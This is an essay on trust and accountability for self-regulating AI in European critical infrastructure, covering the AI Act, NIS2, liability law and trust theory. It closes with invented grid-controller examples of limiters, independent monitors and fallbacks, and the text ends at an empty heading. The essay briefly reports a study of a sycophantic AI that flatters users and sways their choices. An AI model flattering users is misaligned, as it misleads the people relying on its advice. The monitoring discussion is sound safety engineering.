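# Accountability and duty of care for self-regulating AI systems in European critical sectors

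## Background: critical sectors, the actors and the European rulebook

A self-regulating AI system monitors and adjusts its own behaviour to stay within limits set by people. Suppose a water company buys such a system to run its pumps. After the system keeps the pressure within the agreed range through a winter of tests, the company lets it act without human approval. Over the next year, a new housing estate changes the pattern of demand, two pressure sensors age, and the system adjusts to both. One night it raises the pressure in an old district, a main bursts and four houses flood. Nobody at the company chose that pressure, and the supplier can show that the system it delivered passed every test. The householders want compensation, and the regulator wants to know who should have noticed the problem.

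Several bodies of European law bear on that night, and they differ in what they require, from whom and from what date. The definition in *Article 3* of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI) includes systems of this kind, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Trust, Regulation and Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence within the European Region* (Middleton, Letouzé and colleagues, 2022) argues that trust itself is moving from regulators and standards bodies to the machine. Judging that claim requires knowing what regulators and standards bodies do, and for which systems.

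### Which sectors count as critical

Middleton and colleagues discuss four critical sectors: defence, law enforcement and security, healthcare, and transportation. They chose these sectors as high-risk, high-reward cases in which public acceptance depends on trust. EU legislators produced a different list by asking, roughly, what would stop working if an organisation failed.

Two European Union directives, passed together in 2022, list the critical sectors. The NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity, names eleven "sectors of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructures, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, business-to-business management of IT services, public administration and space. A second annex adds seven "other critical sectors", including chemicals, food, waste management and the manufacture of medical devices and vehicles.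 The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with other kinds of disruption, such as natural disasters, accidents and terrorism. It covers nearly the same eleven sectors, with food in place of IT service management.

Only healthcare and transport appear on all three lists. Middleton and colleagues' list omits energy, water and digital networks. Both directives deliberately leave out defence and policing by excluding public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. The exclusion does not extend to these bodies' private suppliers, so a company that runs servers for a police force stays under NIS2 unless its government exempts it.

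The two directives also differ in how they determine which organisations they cover. NIS2 applies automatically to any medium-sized or larger organisation of a listed type, and to smaller ones in special cases, for instance where an interruption could significantly affect public health. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive required each government to identify its critical entities individually by 17 July 2026 and notify them within a month. Any organisation identified this way also falls under NIS2, whatever its size. A small rural water supplier may therefore fall outside both laws even if it uses the same pumps and software as a larger neighbour that is subject to both.

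If a critical sector is one whose failure endangers life, safety or essential services, there is no good reason to prefer one list of such sectors over the others. Together, the lists include seven sectors where a fault in an AI system could quickly hurt people: energy, water, digital networks, healthcare, transport, policing and defence.

### From essential requirements to the CE mark

The EU has extended to AI a method of product regulation that it has used since 1985. People rely on this method when they step into a lift, since few of them know anything about its brakes.

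Legislators first write essential requirements, which state what a product must achieve but give little engineering detail. For high-risk AI, these are in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the user, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The European Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to turn the requirements into detailed technical specifications. Once the Commission cites a finished specification in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Products that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Manufacturers can also prove compliance by other means. CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards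 for AI by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

The next step is conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the requirements. The manufacturer can sometimes do this itself, but in other cases a notified body must do it, meaning an independent organisation designated by a national authority. According to *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022), the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would let a notified body demand full access to the training and testing data, visit the premises where the developers work and, on a reasoned request, read the source code.

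In much of the critical infrastructure, no notified body will be involved. The European Union's amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the AI systems for which notified bodies can seek designation. The list covers only AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and biometric uses, such as facial recognition. The supplier of the pump controller would therefore assess its own system. Makers of regulated products may also assess themselves where the law for their sector allows it, but the amendment requires them to have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. They cannot use this option until those standards or specifications exist.

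After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the provider's own statement that the product complies. No authority awards it, though buyers often mistake it for official approval.

After the sale, national market surveillance authorities take over and can demand documents, order corrections, and have a product withdrawn or recalled. Providers of high-risk AI must also follow their own monitoring plan once the system is in use. But nearly all the formal checks happen before then, and the problems with the pump controller began in its second year.

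Urquhart and colleagues conclude that "trustworthy", in this body of law, means that someone has managed the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as the law prescribes. They distinguish this from trust as a personal attitude. A householder may distrust a system that is trustworthy in the legal sense, or trust one that is not.

### Risk classes and roles in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and, for law enforcement, real-time remote biometric identification in public places. High-risk systems come next and carry most of the Act's duties. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Nathalie Smuha's introductory note to the Act, gives chatbots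 and generators of synthetic images as examples. The great majority of systems fall into the fourth level and face no specific requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first is through product law, if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and sector law requires a third party to assess that product. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses. These include law enforcement, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery follow a variant of the first route, in which only a few articles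 of the Act apply directly and the EU writes matching requirements into each sector's law.

Much depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union redefined in 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience, with no bearing on safety, do not qualify. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a supplier might try to sell the pump controller as an energy saver. The controller should still qualify if a malfunction can burst a main, because the amendment covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. But the supplier is the first to judge whether a failure would have that effect. The Act also lets a provider conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no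 significant risk and so is not high-risk. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

Providers and deployers carry most of the duties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as the water company does. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six categories of actor in all, including importers, distributors and authorised representatives.

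Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system or substantially modifies it. A substantial modification is a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or intended purpose. A company also becomes the provider if it puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. A water company whose own data team retrains the controller could become a provider without having planned to. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

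### What applies now and what comes later

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them days before that date, saying that neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The dates below follow the amended Act, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for the last row, the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

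| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, first eight prohibitions, duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market |
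| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance of AI in certain large EU IT systems |

In early December 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. A hospital or grid company that uses AI must observe the Act's prohibitions, support its staff's AI literacy and meet the transparency rules where they are relevant. The essential requirements on oversight, robustness and record-keeping are a year away at the earliest.

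The high-risk duties may never apply to some systems. A system that was on the market before the relevant date becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals of the 2026 amendment (its opening explanatory paragraphs), one unit sold before that date is enough. For example, a supplier that lawfully sold a single pump controller of a given type and model before 2 December 2027 can go on selling others of that model with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in 2030. The legislators did not settle whether a system that has altered its own behaviour has thereby changed its "design", which is probably the most important gap in the transitional rules for self-regulating systems.

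These rules do not bind the UK, but a British supplier that sells into the EU must comply with them. Middleton and colleagues described British policy in 2022 as relying on audits and on rules for each sector.

### Regulatory duties and civil claims

Most of the law so far consists of regulatory duties. An authority enforces them and can act before anyone suffers harm. Any fine goes to the state, or to the EU's general budget if it comes from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. The flooded householders receive none of this money, so they need a civil claim for compensation, based on either fault or strict liability. In a fault claim, they must show that the defendant was careless or broke a duty. Strict liability applies even if the defendant was careful, but the householders must still prove the damage, its cause and, in a product case, that the product was defective.

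| Law | What it governs | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI systems, according to risk | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
| NIS2 Directive | Cybersecurity of operators in eighteen sectors | National authorities |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Resilience of designated operators to other disruption | National authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity of products with digital elements | Market surveillance authorities |
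| Medical Devices Regulation, Machinery Regulation and similar laws | Safety of one type of product | Market surveillance authorities |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Use of personal data | Data protection authorities; individuals |
| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Strict liability for defective products, software included | Injured people, in court |
| National tort law, including English negligence | Fault liability | Injured people, in court |
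| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Security of essential services | UK sector regulators |
| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Strict liability for defective products | Injured people, in court |

Breaching a regulatory duty does not automatically give rise to a civil claim. The recitals of NIS2 state, for example, that governments need not make the individuals responsible for an organisation's compliance liable to third parties who suffer damage. A claimant may still use the breach as evidence of carelessness, and national law determines how much weight that evidence carries.

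The claims open to the householders depend a good deal on where they live and what burst. In England and Wales, section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991 makes a water company liable, with a few exceptions, for loss caused by water escaping from its pipes, however the escape came about, so the householders would hardly need to mention AI. The dispute over the pump controller would then be between the company and its supplier, and would depend largely on their contract. If the same system had cut off the supply without flooding anyone, section 209 would not help, and the householders would need another basis for their claim.

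## Trust: does it move from institutions to machines?

The householders whose street flooded never chose the pump controller and probably did not know that it existed. If they thought about the matter at all, they assumed that somebody had checked the equipment, perhaps the water company, a regulator or the engineers who write standards. Middleton and colleagues argue that AI makes this assumption inadequate. Their article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, and the argument takes up only a few sentences of its opening paragraph. It runs roughly as follows:

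1. Since the Industrial Revolution, trust has ultimately rested in regulatory systems that governments and standards bodies set up.
2. An AI system can change after release, so that it no longer behaves as it did when it left the factory.
3. People must therefore trust such systems to regulate themselves, within boundaries.

The article cites no source for the history. For the shift itself, it refers to research on how people interact with autonomous machines but names no studies. The rest of the article surveys regulation, testing methods and four sectors, and hardly returns to the question. The claim may still be right, and a short magazine survey cannot argue everything. But the article does not explain who draws the boundaries, or why a machine that changes calls for trust in the machine rather than more frequent inspection.

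The word "self-regulate" is somewhat confusing because it refers here to machines and later to the lightly regulated end of the market, where companies largely police themselves. Trusting a controller to keep water pressure within a range is quite different from trusting an industry to write its own rules.

### Trust, reliance, confidence and trustworthiness

Middleton and colleagues use a definition of trust from a 1998 paper by Denise Rousseau and colleagues in a management journal, which describes it as a psychological state in which someone intends to accept vulnerability because they have positive expectations of another's "intentions or behavior". The "or" matters because a pump controller may have no intentions. If it has none, people can trust it only if expectations about its behaviour are enough.

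Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. To rely on something is to plan as if it will happen, even with some doubt. The water company relies on its controller when it stops staffing the control room at night. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds, but Annette Baier proposed an influential test based on how people react to failure. Someone who merely relied on another person is disappointed, whereas someone who trusted that person can feel betrayed. The owner of a broken alarm clock, for example, is disappointed but not betrayed.

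*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) treats confidence, the favourable expectation that someone will do a particular thing, as only one component of trust. The others are a belief that the person is competent, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal and, on most accounts, a belief about their motives. An engineer can be confident that a rival company's controller works well without trusting it, because the engineer has nothing at stake.

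Trust is an attitude a person holds, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing they trust. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can demonstrate, verify and measure. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research network, quotes that definition and warns that trust is much harder to measure, because it depends on context and mixes reasoning with emotion.

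According to the philosophical literature, people can reduce the risk of trusting someone by monitoring and constraining them, but beyond some threshold, the more they do this, the less they trust. The 2022 claim's idea of "trust within boundaries" is therefore slightly awkward. Each limit and alarm that the water company adds to its controller reduces how much the company needs to trust it, until the company is trusting only the controller's discretion inside the limits.

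Middleton and colleagues also distinguish trust *in* AI from trust *with* AI, though they explain the difference only by example. A doctor who uses an algorithm to screen medical images is an example of trust in AI. Their example of trust with AI is a journalist who uses a social network's algorithm to analyse the sources of a news story, because the algorithm helps the journalist decide whether to trust something else. They expect the two to interact, so that citizens who lose faith in the AI that filters their information will trust other AI less, but they offer no evidence for this. The claim about self-regulating systems, like most of what follows, concerns trust in AI.

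### Whether the premises hold

Sociologists give a similar account of institutions, with a different emphasis. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews research on trust and AI in the public sector. It describes an account in which people in early societies trusted those they knew, while people in modern societies can deal with strangers because licensing, auditing and law enforcement deter or punish anyone who does harm. This supports the view that institutions matter a great deal, but gives less support to the view that trust "resides" in them. On this account, the inspectorate makes it possible for a passenger to trust a lift manufacturer she has never met, so her trust has at least two objects. Laux and colleagues add several more, including the staff who run a system, the technology itself and fellow citizens, and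 note that trust in one affects trust in the others. It is therefore too simple to say that trust had a single object until AI arrived.

Efforts by institutions do not reliably produce trust either. The UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, but these seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies.

The premise that AI changes after release is true of some systems. Middleton and colleagues themselves say that a system may finish learning before release or continue afterwards. If the provider freezes a model, the model does not change, although the conditions around it can. Middleton and colleagues also conflate adaptation with non-determinism, which is a separate property. A frozen language model can give two different answers to the same question, while a controller that keeps learning may give only one at any given moment.

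Older machines change too. Brakes wear, for example, but inspectors know roughly how, so they check them at intervals. Engineers seldom know as much about how a learning controller will change, and this is probably what is new. Organisations also deploy many AI systems without clear plans for continuous evaluation, according to RAi UK.

Even so, people must trust the machine only where no alternative is workable. The water company could instead freeze the controller, approve each change separately, put an engineer in charge or keep its old pumps. Middleton and colleagues' best example of necessary trust is defence. They quote the head of the UK's Strategic Command, who said that no human operator can defend against machines that make thousands of manoeuvres a second, and they infer that future soldiers will probably trust AI out of necessity.

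But necessity fits badly with their own definition of trust, in which someone accepts vulnerability because they expect good behaviour. A soldier with no alternative might use the system without expecting it to behave well. The householders are in a similar position because, as Laux and colleagues point out, citizens often have to use and pay for public services whether or not they want AI involved. People's dependence on machines can therefore grow while their trust stays the same or falls.

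### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Ryan would reject the 2022 claim because he holds that machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust. He distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction about what someone will do, whatever their motives. On the affective account, the person who trusts counts on the other's goodwill. On the normative account, they expect the other to act as they ought to, and can hold them responsible if they do not. AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so it can satisfy only the rational account, which Ryan regards as reliance rather than trust. He also worries that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

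The best reply comes from the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, whose view *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) sets out and criticises. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Goodwill can strengthen it but is not essential. They argue that an AI system's obligations come from the functions its designers intended and those it has acquired through a history of successful performance. On this view, the householders can hold that the controller is supposed to keep the pressure safe, as well as predict that it will, and can call it untrustworthy if it does not.

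This separates trustworthiness from mere reliability, but Song and colleagues cite another philosopher's doubt that something without consciousness or intentions can have obligations as people do. Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues treat trust in AI as a distinct kind of trust, with its own requirements such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Song and colleagues answer that people, not algorithms, presumably have to meet several of these requirements.

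The dispute is partly about words, and an operator can say that she trusts her controller. The difference matters after a failure, because the controller cannot explain itself to the householders, apologise or pay, so any complaint has to go to the people behind it. Song and colleagues include this in their theory by attributing trustworthiness to a whole network of the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the surrounding legal and social system. They set minimum thresholds for the qualities that matter in each, so a very reliable controller would presumably not make up for a water company that nobody could hold to account.

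### Whether trust stays with whoever sets the limits

People may go on trusting institutions even if they can also trust machines. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) distinguish the trust of users, who knowingly deal with a particular AI system, from the trust of the public, who live among many such systems without examining any. They argue that the public distrusts AI because regulation is underdeveloped, and that the remedy is a comprehensive regulatory system that people can see working, with documentation that outsiders can audit. If they are right, the householders have not moved their trust to the controller and still need a regulator they can trust.

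Middleton and colleagues' proposals fit this view better than their opening claim does. They want openness about mistakes, public involvement in design and new assurance standards that deal with non-determinism, and most of this is work for institutions. They also write that the adoption of AI depends on citizens' confidence in how people design and regulate it.

The legal scholar Chiara Toscano goes further in *Technology and (Dis)Trust*, a 2025 collection by Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues. Writing mainly about AI in the workplace, she argues that European regulation has to rest on "institutionalised distrust". People can accept the results because the law treats providers and deployers with suspicion and subjects them to audits and oversight. This agrees with the point about monitoring, since a householder doesn't need to watch the pump controller if someone else is responsible for checking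 it.

A good defence of the 2022 claim is that an institution that sets limits on a system does not choose what the system does within them. A lift inspector can say fairly exactly what a brake will do when the cable fails, but someone who approves a learning controller can say only what range of pressure it must keep to, and perhaps what fallback it has, not which pressure it will set on a given night in its second year. The company, and any regulator behind it, therefore depends more on what the controller does between checks than it did with older equipment. On this reading, the public still trusts institutions, while the institutions rely more on machines. This claim is weaker than that of Middleton and colleagues but easier to defend. It still matters, because householders' trust is justified only to the extent that the company understands its own system.

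How much discretion passes to the machine depends on how strict its limits are and on who can tell when it has crossed them.

### What the AI Act means by "trustworthy"

Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting "trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes. Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission, in its 2021 proposal for the Act, explicitly chose a narrow meaning for that word, under which a system is trustworthy if somebody has judged its risks acceptable. The proposal banned AI with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and relied on conformity assessment before sale to ensure a high level of trustworthiness.

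They object to this because whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, which the proposal left mostly to developers, who have an interest in the answer, rather than to the people who bear the risk. Trustworthiness also has to be maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so they consider it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on the market. The label may also mislead, because a legal stamp of trustworthiness makes it harder to see where people's trust is misplaced. Outside assessors could help, but only if they are impartial, and developers choose and pay the notified bodies that assess them.

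The criticism concerns a draft of the Act, but much of it applies to the final version. Article 9 still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and many providers still assess their own systems. The charge that the Act treats trustworthiness as a one-off label is weaker, since providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (2024) offers a more general defence. Nobody can examine every system they depend on, so people need proxies, and the CE mark is one. It works as a rule of thumb, and human regulators oversee the process behind it. People who rely on the mark have someone's assurance, so they are not relying blindly on a machine. Laux and colleagues themselves add to the defence by observing that the law can enforce trustworthiness, through audits and penalties, but cannot command trust.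 A legislature that regulates trustworthiness and leaves trust to citizens has arguably done all it can, but it should then avoid promising that trust will follow. The defence is also only as strong as the assessment behind the mark, which for the pump controller would be the supplier's own.

Mehmet Unver, in Bogucki and colleagues' collection, makes a related complaint about what he calls displaced trust. He argues that the AI Act turns trustworthiness into compliance, so that audits and checklists replace trust between people. This creates a "trust gap" between systems that meet the rules and systems that people actually trust. He proposes involving citizens' panels in oversight and civil society groups in writing standards. Supporters of the Act could answer that citizens' panels can judge which risks are worth taking but cannot test a controller's software, so much of the oversight would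 still have to rely on technical compliance.

Although Unver mentions a growing reliance on AI as a "quasi-autonomous trustee", the trust he describes ends up mainly with auditors, regulators and their procedures. Middleton and colleagues say trust is leaving these same kinds of institution, so Unver's complaint is nearly the opposite of the 2022 claim, though the two sound similar.

### What surveys and experiments have measured

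KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. They found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published the same year, 62% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% thought workplace AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

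Most people, then, still want institutions to control AI. This is some evidence against the idea that they have transferred their trust to machines, but it does not refute it, since people can call for regulation because they distrust the regulators they have. Both surveys mainly measure opinion about AI in general at one point in time, but the KPMG study also compares results from 17 countries with an earlier round. In those countries, trust in AI had fallen since 2022 while use had risen, as one would expect if people were coming to depend on AI without trusting it more.

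Evidence about particular systems in Europe is thinner. Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 and, from 541 papers, selected 71 on institutional trust and AI in the public sector. They classed 33 of these as empirical, and not one had EU citizens as participants. The studies that come closest to the question compare people with machines, and their results conflict:

- Respondents in one study gave more weight to an algorithm's forecasts than to those of human experts, though they still preferred some human involvement.
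- US residents in another trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, and were less willing to take a case to a court that used an algorithm.
- In Japan, more people trusted a nursing care plan prepared with AI when the researchers assured them that a human remained in the decision loop.
- A survey of Chinese citizens who had just used a tax office's voice robot found no significant link between using it and trust in government.

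The court experiment is the most interesting of these for the 2022 claim, because the algorithm made people less willing to use the institution at all, rather than shifting their trust from the institution to the algorithm. The Japanese result is uncomfortable because, as Laux and colleagues point out, the assurance might raise trust even if the human had little or no effect on the decision.

Labels offer a more direct test, because a certification label is an institution's attempt to pass its credibility on to a product. The results are mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased users' trust in AI, and contrasts it with another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, who explain their result by a "trust tipping point". *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, likewise reports a 2024 study that found no effect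 of AI certification labels. In one paper's account of the tipping point, labels help more with moderately trustworthy systems than with those at either extreme, while in the other's they raise trust only below a certain level of trustworthiness. Either way, a label would do little to raise trust in a system that already seems highly trustworthy.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three scenarios about AI in cars and complete a questionnaire. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of the scenarios, but it led them to expect the technology to be easier to use and to credit it with more benevolence, a human quality. This gives some experimental support to Ryan's fear that the vocabulary of trust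 makes machines seem human.

People's stated trust can also differ from how they act. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers randomly showed 2,610 participants either no label or one of three warnings about an AI system that tends to flatter its users. A plain notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about flattery slightly lowered participants' trust in the system's morals (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and in its performance (by 0.11), but did little to make them less susceptible to its advice.

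This experiment and Dorsch and Deroy's both varied the wording that participants saw, not the institution behind it. To find out whether trust has moved, researchers would need to vary the machine and the institution separately. For instance, they could give the same controller a good or bad record and a strong or weak regulator, then measure which had more effect on the trust of the people who depend on it.

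## Self-regulation within limits: how a system keeps to its bounds

An institution that relies on a machine between checks needs a way to keep it within its limits. Engineers have four main ways of doing this. They can build software that checks and corrects itself, add an independent monitor that can take control away, send doubtful cases to a person, or train a model to follow rules. These methods differ in how much they depend on the system behaving well.

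### What it means for a machine to regulate itself

A thermostat keeps a room's temperature within limits but does not monitor itself. It compares one measurement with one target and switches the heating on or off by a fixed rule. If its sensor ages and reads two degrees too low, the thermostat will overheat the room until somebody notices. A self-regulating AI system also monitors its own behaviour, for instance by checking whether its forecasts are still accurate, and it can change how it makes decisions. The difference is one of degree, since an engineer could add a self-check to a thermostat.

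Self-regulation also differs from autonomy. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) avoid the word "autonomy" because it could imply that a system can change its own goals. They think nobody should consider such a system for safety-related work in open, changing surroundings, because it would be too hard to show that its new goals were appropriate. People set the goals and limits of a self-regulating system, and those limits may leave it a lot of freedom or very little.

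Self-regulation by an industry overlaps with self-regulation by a machine when an AI company publishes rules for its models and trains the models to follow them.

### A voltage controller for a regional grid

An invented example makes the mechanisms easier to compare. A grid company runs a 110-kilovolt (kV) network with twelve substations. If the voltage is too high it can damage equipment, and if it is too low, lines have to carry more current to deliver the same power. Every five minutes a learned controller, which has picked up its method from years of grid data, chooses a target voltage for each substation. Engineers call this target a set-point. The company has surrounded the controller with these limits, whose figures are illustrations and not real grid rules:

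| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Permitted range | Set-points must lie between 107 and 113 kV |
| Rate limit | A set-point may move by at most 0.5 kV every five minutes |
| Monitor | Takes control away if the measured voltage leaves 106 to 114 kV, or after three refused requests in a row |
| Fallback | A simple controller steers the substation back to 110 kV, and an alarm calls an engineer |

The limiter, a short piece of ordinary code between the controller and the substations, applies the range and the rate limit. If the controller sends a forbidden set-point, the limiter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The monitor runs on a separate computer with its own voltage sensors.

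### Software that checks and corrects itself

Engineers often build self-adaptive software around a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Suppose that over two winters thousands of households on the network install heat pumps. The loop would work like this:

1. The software records demand, weather, voltages and the controller's own forecasts.
2. It compares the forecasts with what happened. The forecast of evening demand used to miss by 2% on average and now misses by 5%, which is above the 4% that the company allows.
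3. It chooses a response. It could retrain the controller on recent data, or go back to an earlier version.
4. It installs the chosen version, and the loop starts again.

In "last safe" checkpointing, as Middleton and colleagues call it, engineers keep a copy of the model from a time when it worked well so that they can go back to it. This helps if a recent update has made the controller worse, but not with the heat pumps, because the older copy was trained on even less data about them. Retraining is better here, though it produces a controller that nobody has tested in service and that the law may treat as a new product.

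The loop's obvious weakness is that the software checks its own work. If the demand data are wrong, the comparison in the second step is wrong too. The company also has to prevent the loop from changing the limits. If the third step could change the 113 kV ceiling as well as the forecasts, people would no longer be setting the limits in any useful sense. In 2022, Middleton and colleagues listed the continuous assurance of adaptive models and the detection of problems before a critical failure as research challenges.

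### An independent monitor and a simpler controller

In the second mechanism, run-time assurance, engineers assume that nobody can fully verify the learned controller, so they verify a much simpler controller and the switch that hands control to it. The simple controller takes over only when conditions become unsafe. On the grid, it works much like a thermostat. If the voltage is too far from 110 kV, the controller moves it one step closer, waits, and measures again. It wastes more energy than the learned controller, but an engineer can work out what it will do in any situation.

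In a normal hour, these safeguards do very little. Between five and six on a November evening, the learned controller issues 144 set-points, twelve for each substation. Demand rises as people come home, which lowers the voltage at the far ends of long lines, so the controller raises one rural substation from 110 to 111.5 kV in three steps. The limiter passes all 144 set-points, the monitor's sensor readings stay well within range, and the engineer on duty doesn't need to act.

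A sensor at the end of a line fails and reports a very low voltage. The controller responds by raising the set-point at the nearest substation from 110 kV at 14:00 to 113 kV at 14:30, in six permitted steps. At 14:35 it requests 113.5 kV, and the limiter blocks the request. The limiter blocks it again at 14:40 and 14:45. After the third blocked request, the monitor switches control of the substation to the simple controller, which brings the voltage back down while the engineer looks for the fault.

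The limits contained this error but did not detect it. For half an hour every set-point was wrong but within the permitted range, so the monitor did not act. That may be acceptable if the company chose the range so that no set-point within it would cause serious harm in half an hour. Somebody at the company has to make and record that judgement.

The monitor also has to act early enough. Suppose equipment is at risk above 115 kV, the voltage can rise by 0.1 kV a minute, and the simple controller needs ten minutes to take effect. The voltage could then rise by another 1 kV after the handover, so the monitor has to step in at 114 kV or below. In general, the trigger has to be below the danger point by at least the fastest plausible rate of rise multiplied by the time the fallback needs to take effect. The fastest rise may be caused by something other than the controller. If a large factory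 suddenly disconnects, the voltage can jump much faster than the rate limit would allow, so a company that considered only its own set-points would leave too small a margin.

A monitor is also useful only if it fails in different ways from the system it watches. A monitor that relied on the broken sensor would have read the same false voltage. The problem is harder when the monitor is itself a learned model, and Middleton and colleagues list judging the independence of models trained on common data as another research challenge. If that data includes no heat pumps, both models may misjudge a street full of them. For a controller that stops responding, they mention a cheap remedy, the watchdog timer, which triggers the fallback if no signal arrives in time.

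### When every set-point is permitted

On a windy night in March, wind farms in the east of the region are producing a lot of power. The controller learned in training to reduce energy losses, so it raises the voltage at the eastern substation to 113 kV. At a higher voltage, a line carries the same power with less current and so loses less energy. The controller also lowers the voltage at a western substation to 107 kV to reduce demand. Each change takes half an hour and stays within the rate limit.

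But a line connects the two substations, and the 6 kV difference between its ends drives extra current that heats the line without doing useful work. This current and the wind power together overload the line, and an automatic switch disconnects it. The power shifts to a second line, which also overloads and disconnects, and several towns lose their supply. The limiter had passed every request, and the monitor, which checks one substation at a time, had found nothing wrong.

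Burton and McDermid would call this a systemic failure, which arises from interactions between the parts of a system, or between the system and its surroundings. Traditional safety analysis examines the effects of component failures, but no component failed here. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to specify. The company intended to keep the region supplied but specified a range for each substation.

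The company can add a rule that neighbouring substations may not differ by more than 4 kV. That would have prevented this blackout, but other harmful combinations may remain. If set-points move in steps of 0.5 kV, each substation has 13 permitted settings, and the twelve together have 13^12, or about 23 trillion, combinations. Testing each substation separately covers only 156 individual settings. A better remedy is to run every proposed set of twelve through a simulation of the whole network before the limiter passes it. Middleton and colleagues describe such simulations, called digital twins, as a way to test AI before release, but here the company would use one continuously. This check would still depend on how well the simulation matched the real grid, including any changes to the grid since the simulation's last update.

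ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any fault in a component. Engineers search for conditions that expose a weakness, then change the design or restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical target for conditions that nobody has found. They conclude that engineers should also aim for resilience, the ability to absorb events that nobody foresaw. On the power grid, this might mean keeping enough spare line capacity that losing one line does not cause the next to fail.

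### Sending doubtful cases to a person

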